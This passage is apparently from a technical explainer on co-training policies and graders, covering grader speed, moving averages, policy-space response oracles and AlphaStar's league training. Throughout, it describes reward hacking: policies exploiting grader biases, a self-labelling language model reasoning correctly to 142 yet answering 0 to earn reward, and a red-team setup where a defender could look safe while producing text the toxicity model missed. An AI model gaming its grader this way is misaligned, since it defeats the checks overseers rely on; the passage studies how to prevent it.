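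In this idealised version, the penalty alone ends the cycle, and slowing the grader removes the swings on the way to equilibrium. With steps of realistic size, the grader's speed can determine whether the pair settles at all, because the spiral shrinks only if e·d is less than t. With d = 0.1 and a weak penalty of t = 0.05, the pair spirals outwards if the grader learns as fast as the policy, but settles if the grader learns at less than half the policy's speed. Slowing the grader can remove cycling, but only when something also restrains the policy.

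Slowing the grader too much makes its bias decay slowly, and the policy keeps exploiting the bias that remains. Well below the threshold, the bias decays at a rate of only about e/t. With t = 0.2, reducing e from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the return to equilibrium about 200 times slower.

A more general theorem covers training in which one player's learning rate shrinks faster than the other's. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) used it to show that image GANs converge to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can gain from a small change. The theorem requires the faster player to settle on a stable response whenever the slower one is held fixed. The length game without a penalty fails this condition, because a policy facing a fixed positive y would lengthen its answers forever. With the penalty, the policy settles at x = y/t.

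Heusel and colleagues did the opposite of slowing the grader. Their discriminator normally learns faster than the generator, because a generator that changes too quickly keeps pushing the discriminator into new regions before it can pass on what it has learned. When both learn at the same speed, the theory guarantees only that they repeatedly return to a neighbourhood of the solution, and that neighbourhood can be very large.

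Language model developers haven't settled on whether to speed up or slow down the discriminator either. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains its discriminator for several steps per policy update, on the grounds that a single step leaves it behind the policy and open to reward hacking. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains its discriminator to tell the model's answers from human ones, and updates it only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below a threshold, so that it does not become too strong for the policy. Both methods also train the discriminator on stored outputs, so update speed is only one part of each design.

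### An average is a slow grader with a shrinking step

Let gₙ be the score that the nth grader gives an answer, and avgₙ the mean of the first n scores. The total of n scores is the previous total plus the new score, so n·avgₙ = (n − 1)·avgₙ₋₁ + gₙ. Dividing by n and rearranging gives:

avgₙ = avgₙ₋₁ + (1/n)(gₙ − avgₙ₋₁)

When the nth grader joins a uniform pool, it moves the pool's average score 1/n of the way towards its own. The pool therefore acts as a slow grader, with a step that shrinks from 1/10 in round 10 to 1/100 in round 100. A moving average of scores follows the same formula with a constant rate r in place of 1/n. At a rate of 0.1, the latest 44 graders hold 99% of the weight however long the run lasts, whereas all graders in a uniform pool count equally. The convergence theorem for fictitious play applies to the uniform average but not to a moving average with a constant rate.

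The formula is exact for averaged scores, but it does not generally hold for averaged network weights. Suppose a grader multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. A grader with weights 2 and 0.5 leaves the input unchanged, and so does one with weights 0.5 and 2. The average of their scores also equals the input, but averaging their weights gives 1.25 and 1.25, which multiply the input by about 1.56. The error is smaller for checkpoints that are close together in one run, because small changes in weights alter a network's output almost proportionally.

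Weight averaging is much cheaper than keeping a pool, though, because the developer stores one extra network and runs it once per answer.

### Remembering old exploits and catching new ones

We can use the three-exploit game to compare the two kinds of average on the same graders. In this game, an exploit stops earning reward once graders with 20% of the total weight catch it. The numbers below are illustrations, not measurements from real training.

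Suppose the graders from rounds 1 to 10 all guard against exploit A, and no later grader does. In a uniform pool, those ten graders still make up 20% of the pool at round 50, so the protection lasts until then. A moving average of scores with a rate of 0.1, starting from a grader that catches nothing, gives the same ten graders 65% of the weight after round 10. That share then falls by a tenth each round and stays above 20% for only 11 more rounds.

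The advantage reverses when the policy finds a new exploit. As before, a uniform pool of 100 graders needs 25 new ones before the exploit scores the same as honesty and a 26th before it scores lower, while the moving average needs three.

Lowering the moving average's rate lengthens its memory but slows its response. The table assumes that initially all graders catch an old exploit and none catches the new one.

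| Type of average | New graders needed to reach 20% against a new exploit | Rounds the old protection lasts without renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average, rate 0.1 | 3 | 15 |
| Moving average, rate 0.01 | 23 | 160 |
| Uniform pool of 10 graders | 3 | 40 |
| Uniform pool of 100 graders | 25 | 400 |

For a moving average, the memory is about seven times as long as the response time, whatever the rate. For a uniform pool, it is 16 times as long, apart from rounding, and both the memory and the response time grow as the pool ages.

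The moving average's limited memory matters in long training runs. Suppose each new grader guards against the last exploit the policy used, and the policy responds to the average of all graders so far. With a uniform pool, the policy exploits in 10 of the first 100 rounds, but only once in the last 50. With a moving average at a rate of 0.1, starting from the first grader, it exploits in 29 of the first 100 rounds and in 12 of the last 50. The policy's returns to exploiting don't become rarer, because no protection lasts more than 15 rounds unless it is renewed.

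### Slow teachers in language models

Several recent experiments vary how fast the source of supervision changes. In most of them, that source is a *teacher*, an earlier or smoothed copy of the policy.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on math questions without using the correct answers. In one version, a teacher writes eight answers to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The policy earns a reward for matching that label. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the policy's. Each update moves them toward the policy's current weights by a fraction that falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 over the run. The step also shrinks in a uniform pool, but here the average is of model weights. By the end of a 300-step run, the starting model still makes up just over a fifth of the teacher.

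When the current policy votes on its own labels, it can raise its reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. In one example, it reasoned correctly to 142 and then gave 0 as its final answer. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 questions, and it scored 73.4% on MATH500 before training collapsed and 2.8% afterward. With the slow teacher, the same model reached 77.8% and training remained stable.

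They also tested a teacher that never moved. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

| Policy and training questions | MATH500, moving teacher | MATH500, frozen teacher | GSM8K, moving teacher | GSM8K, frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 80.8% | 79.2% | 92.4% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 49.8% | 47.0% | 79.3% | 78.9% |
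| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | 80.6% | 78.0% | 94.0% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | 49.8% | 45.0% | 78.6% | 76.7% |

The moving teacher did better in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.6 points, because its labels improved during training. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they became more accurate as the policy improved, while the frozen teacher's labels stayed at around 25% accuracy. Correct answers were still a better source of reward on harder problems. When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on DAPO-14k, rewards based on correct answers gave 86.6% on MATH500, six points more than the moving teacher's labels.

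Zhang and colleagues compared a moving teacher with a frozen one. In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 teacher update schedules on Qwen3-8B. The teacher is given a successful answer from another attempt, or other feedback, and the policy learns to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities instead of receiving a reward from it. The schedules included copying the policy into the teacher every 1 to 50 steps, moving averages and a frozen teacher. Guo and colleagues then ran some of these schedules for longer on the same chemistry questions.

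| How the teacher updates | Accuracy after 100 steps | Accuracy in the longer runs, after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the policy every 2 steps | 22.5% | not run |
| Copies the policy every 10 steps | 66.9% | not run |
| Copies the policy every 50 steps | 75.5% | 0% |
| Moving average, rate 0.04 | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Never | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Copies the policy only after checks | not run | 80.6% |

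Rare copying looked best after 100 steps but was the worst choice after 300. At step 150, the teacher copied the policy when the policy's output was unusually random. By step 189, the policy was producing repetitive text and its accuracy had fallen to zero. Later copies put the damaged policy into the teacher, so the policy never recovered. Training on this schedule collapsed with all three random seeds in both chemistry and biology, but not in physics or tool use.

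The most successful schedule copied the policy only if enough steps had passed, its reward had risen since the last copy, and its longest answers were not far longer than average. It made only three copies, and without the reward check, training collapsed at step 218. Developers face a similar risk if they rarely replace the grader, since one bad replacement will score the policy for a long time. It would be sensible to test each new grader before it takes over.

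Other experiments give conflicting results on whether the teacher should be updated at all. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found that a frozen teacher was stable but weaker, that training diverged when the current policy served as its own teacher, and that a moving average did best. In *VISD* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, a moving average reached a higher final reward than a teacher that copied the policy every ten steps. But in *Self-Distilled Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026), a frozen teacher beat a moving average on all three datasets, for example by 0.263 to 0.246 on movie recommendations. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also found that a frozen teacher did better. The paper suggests that the policy learned to sound more confident, and that when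 it became the teacher, it trained the next policy to sound even more confident.

The rate may explain some of this disagreement. Both studies that favoured a frozen teacher used a moving average with a rate of 0.05, which reduces the starting model's weight in the teacher to below 1% within 90 steps. *PE-OPSD* (2026) compared several rates on an image generator over 500 steps. A rate of 0.001 worked best, 0.01 was slightly worse, and 0.1 substantially degraded the images. The frozen teacher kept up at first, but its results levelled off lower. The successful moving average in *Co-rewarding* used an average rate of about 0.005, also far below 0.05, but the tasks differ too much to establish a general threshold.

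A teacher of this kind follows the policy, but a grader in a chase works against it. The main danger with a teacher is that it and the policy drift in the same direction, and a lag helps by keeping the teacher independent for longer. But in the length game, a lag made the swings larger. The success of slow teachers is therefore weak evidence that a slow grader would stop a policy from cycling through exploits.

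*LoopRPT* (2026) is closer to the grader case because its teacher sets a baseline inside the reward. The policy can repeat its internal computation a variable number of times before answering. Without the teacher's baseline and the accompanying KL penalty, the policy collected reward by stopping early, and its accuracy collapsed. A frozen teacher prevented the collapse, and a moving-average teacher did better.

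### Changing the speed of an actual grader

Fewer experiments vary the speed of a separate reward model or verifier. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrained a reward model at different intervals while a small language model learned to summarise posts. Longer intervals led to higher final scores from a gold reward model, which stands in for human judgement, and to better scores at the same distance from the starting policy. Shorter intervals may still be better when the policy is updated only a few times in total.

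That result favours rare updates, perhaps because of their effect on the value function rather than because they prevent a chase. Policy training uses this network to predict future reward, and it becomes inaccurate whenever the reward model changes. The paper suggests that frequent retraining left it too little time to recover. Retraining the reward model still clearly helped. The policy's win rate was 59.7% with ordinary training, 68.6% with two rounds of reward modelling and 74.9% with five, in runs with a single random seed. Most of the gain came by the fourth round.

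A frozen grader is the extreme case of a slow one, and two experiments on verifiers suggest that it is too slow. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the verifier lowered results on all five benchmarks, and the frozen verifier's error rate rose as the policy changed. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains a model to solve problems and check its own solutions. Without verification training, checking and revising an answer improved accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

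Updating a verifier carelessly can be worse than freezing it. In a comparison method that *CoVerRL* tested on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the verifier learned to reject every solution, and final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. *CoVerRL* prevented this by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect training examples and a different training algorithm, not by slowing the verifier. Hong and colleagues, who updated their reward model at every step, likewise credit its stability to how they built its training examples. So when a grader becomes unstable, it makes sense to check its training data before slowing its updates.

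### Moving averages in self-play

Small games allow a more direct test of cycling, because researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) trained players against themselves and penalised each one for departing from a moving average of its own weights. The baselines instead pulled each player towards choosing every action equally often. The experiments covered nine variants of three small games, with 24 random seeds each.

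In eight of the nine games, either the latest player or the moving average had the lowest exploitability by a statistically significant margin. The exception was a biased form of rock–paper–scissors, where the methods did not differ significantly. The gap was especially large in a version of the card game Goofspiel where players also had to navigate a grid to choose each card. Exploitability there was 0.105 for the moving average, 0.280 for the latest player and 0.429 for the better baseline. Maidment and colleagues averaged weights because averaging a neural network's strategy in every situation is impractical. Their results show that averaging weights can work, even though it does not reproduce an average of strategies.

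The length game helps explain why. If the penalty pulls x towards a moving average of the policy's past values instead of towards zero, the swings still die out for any positive penalty strength when steps are very small. Applying the same smoothing to the grader made the swings grow.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found a moving average of the policy useful, in this case as the final player of an online strategy game. In each of three large runs, the averaged policy was weaker than the latest policy for the first few thousand iterations. From iteration 4,000 it was stronger at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 Elo points, or an expected score of about 59% against the latest policy. Both projects smoothed the policy, so for co-training they support a moving anchor for the policy more than a moving average of the grader.

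## Solving for the weights of the pool: policy-space response oracles

A uniform pool gives every past grader the same weight, and a moving average weights graders by age. Neither takes account of what each grader catches. *Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, instead calculates the weights from a table of how the stored models score against each other. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for agents that play games. Applied to co-training, the loop would run as follows:

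1. Store one policy and one grader.
2. Run every stored policy against every stored grader, and enter the average score of each pairing in a *payoff table*.
3. Solve the table for a mixture of policies and a mixture of graders. The procedure that does this is the *solver*.
4. Freeze both mixtures, then train a new policy against the mixture of graders and a new grader against the mixture of policies.
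5. Add the new models to the pools, fill in the missing entries and return to step 3.

An *oracle* is any procedure that returns a best response, and here it is a run of reinforcement learning. Because the mixtures stay frozen during step 4, each new model trains against a fixed target.

Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods are this loop with different solvers.

| Where the solver puts the weight | Resulting method |
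|---|---|
| On the opponent's current copy, which is still learning | Independent learning, or self-play if one model plays both sides |
| On the opponent's latest frozen copy | Iterated best response, which produces the endless chase |
| Equally on all frozen copies | Fictitious play |
| On frozen copies according to the table's Nash equilibrium | Double oracle |

H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published the double oracle method in 2003. They developed it for planning against an adversary, according to *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a 2024 survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues. Meanwhile, researchers who evolved competing populations were building archives of old strategies, because their populations kept losing traits that later became useful again.

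Double oracle stops when neither player can find a response that improves on its mixture. In a finite game it must eventually stop, because each round that finds an improvement adds at least one new strategy.

### The three exploits again

The run below applies double oracle to the three-exploit game, with the same move order and tie-breaking rules as the fictitious play example.

| Round | Weights on guards A / B / C | New policy | Solved mixture of policies | New grader guards | Duality gap after the round |
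|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | A | all A | A | 1 |
| 2 | 100% / 0% / 0% | B | all B | B | 0.5 |
| 3 | 50% / 50% / 0% | C | all C | C | 0.13 |
| 4 | 33% / 33% / 33% | Honest | all honest | nothing new | 0 |

Fictitious play also reached equal thirds in round 4, but its weights then drifted until exploit A worked again. Double oracle avoids this drift because policy A is still a row in the table, and that row would score more than 0.8 if the solver took too much weight away from guard A. At the solved weights, no stored policy can average more than the table's equilibrium value, so no exploit in the table can return as long as the table is accurate.

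The gain is larger when the policy discovers an exploit late. If the policy finds C when a uniform pool already holds 30 graders that guard only A and B, the pool needs eight more graders, whereas a solver needs only one because it can immediately give that grader a third of the weight.

The grader has many equilibrium mixtures, so choosing among them needs some care. If the solver returns weights of 20%, 20% and 60%, exploits A and B score exactly as much as honesty, and a small error in the table could make one of them score more. A developer can ask the solver for the equilibrium in which the best exploit scores least, which has weights of one third each.

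### Errors, costs and worst cases

The guarantee depends on the quality of the best responses. Bighashdel and colleagues say that with a Nash solver and learned responses, the method still converges in a finite game as long as training has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. But a run that misses an exploit looks the same as one where none exists. The survey therefore uses the term *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium* for a result that nobody could improve on with the available computing power.

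A Nash solver can also give some stored opponents no weight, so new models never train against them. Lanctot and colleagues prevented this by giving every stored agent a minimum weight. In Leduc poker, minimums that added up to 40% of the total lowered exploitability the most. In a pool of 20 graders, that would guarantee each grader only 2%. A guard needs 20% in the three-exploit game, so a minimum cannot replace a good solver.

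Their experiments suggest that a fairly small pool can help a lot. In a laser-tag game, agents that had learned together lost between 34% and 72% of their reward when they faced agents from another run of the same experiment. A parallel version of PSRO with ten levels of stored agents reduced the loss to between 5.5% and 15%. On the map with the largest original loss, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. In Leduc poker, PSRO improved faster at first than Heinrich and Silver's neural version of fictitious play, but ended up more exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that this is because fictitious play averages behaviour at each decision, which gives a more precise mixture than choosing one whole policy per game.

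The payoff table grows with the square of the pool's size. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, played 3,000 games of Leduc poker for each entry. Going from 20 models a side to 21 adds 41 entries, or 123,000 games, while each new model trained on 100,000 games. The paper doesn't count the evaluation games as part of PSRO's training experience, so it understates how many games PSRO needs.

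A table of graders would take less compute to fill in, because a new grader can score stored answers. With 30 policies, 30 graders and 500 stored answers per policy, the full table requires 450,000 scores, and adding one more policy and grader requires another 30,500. Bighashdel and colleagues also describe ways to train several levels of the pool in parallel, share one network among all its members, or avoid filling in the whole table.

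Exploitability can rise between rounds because the solver considers only stored opponents. McAleer and colleagues show this with a three-move game in which the second move beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and all other pairings draw. If both players have only the first move, their combined exploitability is 2. Each then adds the second move, and at the table's equilibrium both always play it. The third move now beats each of them by 2, so their combined exploitability doubles to 4.

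Their *anytime* version instead gives each player the mixture of its stored moves with the best worst-case payoff against any possible opponent. In this game, each player plays the first move two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, which lowers exploitability to 4/3. Adding a move to the pool cannot make the best available mixture worse, so exploitability never rises.

Calculating that mixture exactly is infeasible in a large game, so the practical version trains one opponent continuously and shifts the weights towards stored models that do well against it. For a grader pool, this would move weight towards the graders that catch the policy while the policy is still training. This doesn't guarantee that exploitability won't rise, but it rarely rose in the experiments. In a game with continuous moves, ordinary PSRO took about five million episodes to get back to the exploitability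 of its random starting point, while the anytime version stayed less exploitable throughout. In Leduc poker with neural networks, the anytime version was steadier than ordinary PSRO but only about as good.

The anytime method can get stuck at high exploitability unless each new best response differs from the stored ones. Bighashdel and colleagues also report an objection to the argument for this method: the best available mixture cannot get worse as a pool grows, whichever solver chose the additions. A developer can therefore train against one set of weights and calculate another for final use.

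Double oracle can also be extremely slow. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) constructs a game in which two players each pick a number and the larger one wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to pick the highest number allowed. But the best response to a pool is never more than one above the highest number in it, so the pool's highest number rises by at most one each round. If the players write their numbers as 20 binary digits, the game has only a few dozen states but more than a million possible numbers, and from a random start double oracle needs hundreds of thousands of rounds on average. This doesn't depend on unlucky tie-breaking, because every best response is unique.

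Exploits that vary by degree might behave similarly. If each new grader catches padding only up to the length it has seen, and the policy does best by going slightly further, the pool could fill with graders whose limits differ by only a sentence. But Zhang and Sandholm's games are worst cases. They note that tens or hundreds of rounds usually give strong play, even in games too large to enumerate.

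### Keeping the pool varied and small

A developer can reward a new model for differing from the stored ones as well as for scoring well. Bighashdel and colleagues list six measures of difference. Some compare how the models behave, and others compare their results in the payoff table. Measured by results, two graders that both guard A are duplicates even if their architectures differ. However, their survey cites work showing that several of these measures can increase without bringing the pool closer to equilibrium. That work proposes a measure tied to exploitability instead.

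The pool also grows large when the equilibrium mixes many strategies and each round adds only one. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Play PSRO*, illustrate this with six strategies in a ring, where each beats one neighbour and loses to the other. Playing every second strategy equally often is an equilibrium, and a loop that starts with one strategy has to collect at least five before it holds all three strategies in such a mix. The paper slightly overstates the number by saying that a method adding single strategies has to collect all six.

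Self-Play PSRO adds a mixed strategy in each round as well as the usual best response. It trains a second agent against the opponent's current best response and stores the average of that agent's behaviour over the round. In experiments, this usually reduced exploitability much faster than the anytime method did, and it required more computation but no extra games. The equivalent for graders would be to train a new model to reproduce the average verdict of several old ones. In the three-exploit game, one grader that gave every exploit 2/3 could replace all three guards, if a single network could represent it.

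Pruning graders is safer than pruning policies. If two graders have identical columns, removing one leaves the table's equilibrium value unchanged, although the two might have differed on a future exploit. But at the end of the double oracle run, the honest policy has all the weight and the three exploiting policies have none. If the developer deletes those three to save space, the table has one row left, in which every grader gives the honest policy 0.8, so the solver may put all the weight on guard A, and exploit B scores 1 again. Developers should therefore keep past exploits in the table, or at least samples of their outputs, even when the solver gives them zero weight.

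### Language models in the loop

An early use of this method with language models was the red-team game in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before release. One pool held attackers, which tried to draw harmful content out of a chat model over several turns, and the other held defenders. Both sides used models with 3 billion parameters. In each round, reinforcement learning trained a new attacker and a new defender against the solved mixture of the other side's pool, with a bonus for outputs that differed in meaning from those of the stored models.

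Ma and colleagues argue that training an attacker against one fixed defender makes its attacks repetitive. In one example they give, two themes accounted for about 78% of the attacks. Training against a pool of defenders encourages more varied attacks.

A separate toxicity model, trained on human safety preferences, scored every exchange. Ma and colleagues used those scores to compute the payoffs and to measure exploitability. A defender could therefore appear safe while producing harmful text that the toxicity model missed, and an attacker could succeed by provoking harmless text that it flagged. The pools protect attackers and defenders from overfitting to one opponent, but both still train against a single fixed grader.

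*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reads the code of the stored opponents, or a summary of it, and writes each new policy as a program to beat them. In the simplest version, the model's first attempt enters the pool. In the second, the model revises a losing program up to ten times. The third uses AlphaEvolve, a system that generates many variants of a program and selects among them.

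They ran the loop for 20 rounds on two games. In rock–paper–scissors, with 1,000 throws per match, they tested the result against 43 hand-written programs. In Leduc poker, with 100 hands per match, they tested it against a near-optimal player and two very simple ones.

| How the loop makes a new policy | Rock–paper–scissors: average return | Rock–paper–scissors: worst loss | Leduc poker: average return | Leduc poker: worst loss |
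|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, one attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Language model, with revisions | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

In both games, the worst loss shrank as the search for a best response became more thorough. However, there were few test opponents, so an opponent trained specifically against these programs might do much better. Gemini's training data may also have included strategies for both games.

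Without information about its opponents, the model still had an average return of 135.3 in rock–paper–scissors, but its worst loss was 614.2. Showing it the five opponents with the most weight generally worked better than showing it only those above a minimum weight. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often put almost all its weight on the newest policy, so the minimum left the model with only one opponent to study. A grader trained only on the most heavily weighted exploit could similarly become too narrow.

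### A payoff table for graders

For a pool of graders, each entry in the table would be the average score that one grader gives to one stored policy's answers on a fixed set of prompts. Unlike in poker, where the rules determine who won, the payoff here comes from the grader being evaluated, and the table does not measure whether the answers were good.

This can mislead the solver badly. Add a harsh grader to the three-exploit game that gives every answer 0.1.

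| | Guards A | Guards B | Guards C | Harsh grader | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Exploit B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Exploit C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |

A solver that is given only the graders' scores and minimizes the policy's score puts all its weight on the harsh grader. This is the grader side's only equilibrium strategy, and it gives honesty and exploitation the same score.

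With the last column, the developer can solve for more useful weights, those that maximize the honest policy's margin over the best exploit. Equal weights on the three guards give a margin of 0.8 − 0.67 = 0.13, while the harsh grader alone gives none. Finding the best weights is still a linear program, the same kind of calculation that solves a zero-sum table.

The extra column requires one set of labels per policy rather than one per pairing, because an answer's true quality does not depend on who grades it. Labelling 200 answers for each of 30 policies takes 6,000 labels, plus 200 for each new policy. For some mathematics problems, an exact checker can supply the labels. Otherwise, the developer needs people or a stronger model to label the answers. If an exploit fools these labellers too, the table will record the policy that uses it as good, and the solver will favour the graders that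 reward the exploit.

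## League training in AlphaStar: prioritised opponents and dedicated exploiters

In StarCraft II, two players build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. The rules determine the winner, so no labellers are needed. In 2019, DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the game against a large pool of opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues call the method *league training* in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Like response-oracle methods, it keeps frozen copies of past players, but it replaces the solver with a simple rule for choosing opponents. It also adds *exploiters*, players trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

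### Who plays whom

Every agent starts as a network that imitates human games, then improves by reinforcement learning. Training periodically adds a frozen copy of each agent to the league. Each agent has one of three roles.

| Role | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Returns to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents and past players of every kind | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
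| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past copies when it is losing badly | When it beats all the main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | A quarter of the time |

The main agents, which are the ones DeepMind wanted to use, play 35% of their games against current main agents (self-play) and 50% against the whole collection of past players, facing the harder ones more often. The remaining 15% are against past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters they still struggle against. If there are no such opponents, these games also become self-play.

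An exploiter can help the main agent improve even if it loses to everyone else. For example, it may discover an early attack that works only against the current main agent, which exposes a weakness to fix. Restarting the exploiter from the imitation network makes it search again instead of refining its last discovery. DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws rather than trying to beat everybody.

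The full league trained 12 agents at once. Each of StarCraft's three races, or sides with different units, had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Each agent used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, so three-quarters of the chips trained exploiters. The league accumulated almost 900 frozen players. On the game's official server, the final main agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

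### Choosing opponents by difficulty

Fictitious self-play gives every past player the same share of games. Vinyals and colleagues found that this wastes many games on opponents that the learner already beats almost every time. Their alternative is *prioritised fictitious self-play*. If x is the learner's win rate against a past player B, the learner meets B with probability

f(x) / (the sum of f over all past players)

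The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where x is the learner's win rate against an opponent. It favours opponents that beat the learner, and a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest ones. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), is largest at a win rate of 50% and favours evenly matched opponents. It suits a learner that would lose nearly every game against the hardest opponents and learn little from them. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use it.

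Suppose the pool holds 19 ordinary players and one exploiter, and the learner beats each ordinary player in 95% of games. The table shows the exploiter's share of the games as the learner gets better at beating the exploiter.

| Learner's win rate against the exploiter | Uniform | 1 − x | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 49% | 94% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 34% | 84% | 22% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

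In the first row, the squared rule gives the exploiter a weight of 0.9² = 0.81 and each ordinary player 0.05² = 0.0025. The exploiter's share is therefore 0.81 / (0.81 + 19 × 0.0025), or 94%. DI-engine's *starcraft player*, part of an open-source version of the league, uses squared weights.

Prioritising also changes the learner's objective. Vinyals and colleagues argue that an exploit is often a strong but rare strategy, and that a learner facing a uniform mixture can ignore it. In the example, the learner wins 91% of its games on average while losing nine in ten to the exploiter. A more careful style that beat each of the 20 opponents 85% of the time would lower that average, so a learner trained under uniform sampling would keep the weakness.

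Suppose the learner can mix the two styles and adjusts the mixture gradually. With weights of 1 − x, it settles at win rates of 68% against the exploiter and 87% against the others. With squared weights, the win rates are 78% and 86%. Prioritising thus moves the goal from the best average towards the best worst case, which a solved mixture aims at directly. A larger p moves the goal further in that direction.

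The rule depends on current win rates. An opponent that the learner always beats gets a weight of zero, so training games alone would not reveal that the learner had later forgotten how to beat it. AlphaStar's developers ran separate evaluation games throughout training to keep the win-rate estimates up to date.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar's components in a smaller setup with one map, one race and main agents only. They measured strength as an Elo rating against fixed test agents. They measured forgetting as the learner's win rate against the past version of itself that it beat least often, averaged over training.

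| Opponents during training | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half prioritised pool | 1540 | 71% |
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
| Prioritised pool only | 1273 | 70% |
| Uniform pool only | 1143 | 69% |

Any pool prevented much of the forgetting, and how the learner sampled from it made almost no difference. In strength, however, self-play alone nearly matched the best combination, while the two pools without self-play were far weaker. The paper gives two conflicting formulas for converting Elo gaps into win rates. Depending on the formula, the combination's win rate is only 51% or 52% against self-play, and 73% or 84% against the uniform pool.

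A plausible reason is that a learner training only on past players spends much of its time on opponents weaker than itself. Prioritising among past players recovers some of the lost strength, and adding current opponents recovers the rest. Fictitious play's guarantee applies to the average of all past strategies after many rounds, so a weak latest agent in a short run doesn't contradict it.

Adding main exploiters to the best combination raised the main agents' Elo from 1540 to 1693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. *Relative population performance*, the result that one league's equilibrium mixture of players achieves against another's, rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. The Elo gain may be somewhat overstated, since 20 of the 57 test agents were early league exploiters from the full run, and a league that trains with league exploiters gets practice against similar opponents.

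These experiments ran for at most 10 billion steps, about a twentieth as many as a main agent took in the full run. A longer run would give self-play more time to cycle and a pool more time to fill with weak players, so the ranking might change.

All the agents in the table were also trained with a KL penalty, separate from the opponent pools, that pulled them towards the network that imitated human play. For agents that started from that network, adding the penalty raised Elo from 1020 to 1400, a gain almost as large as the gap between the uniform pool and the best combination. In the length game, a penalty of this kind was enough to end the cycle. In StarCraft it also keeps the agent trying human strategies that random exploration would hardly ever find. The 46% for self-play therefore comes from an agent trained with the penalty, and one trained without it might forget more.

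The study did not test a slowly changing opponent. In self-play the opponent changes as fast as the learner, while the players in the pool never change. The table shows that training against a pool reduces forgetting compared with self-play, but a slowly changing opponent might reduce it as much with less compute.

### Did the full league stop cycling?

In the full run, the researchers calculated the equilibrium mixture over all the league's players at each point in training. This mixture put most of its weight on recent players, which would be unlikely if old strategies kept coming back. Newer main agents also consistently beat older ones.

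The league as a whole still contained cycles. Vinyals and colleagues counted trios in which each player beats the next in at least 70% of games, as in rock–paper–scissors. About 3 million of these trios included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but that explains little of the difference. Judging by how often each role saved copies, main agents made up at most 29% of the players, so trios of only main agents were about 2% of all possible trios but less than 0.01% of the cycles. The league kept many one-sided strategies while its main agents improved steadily.

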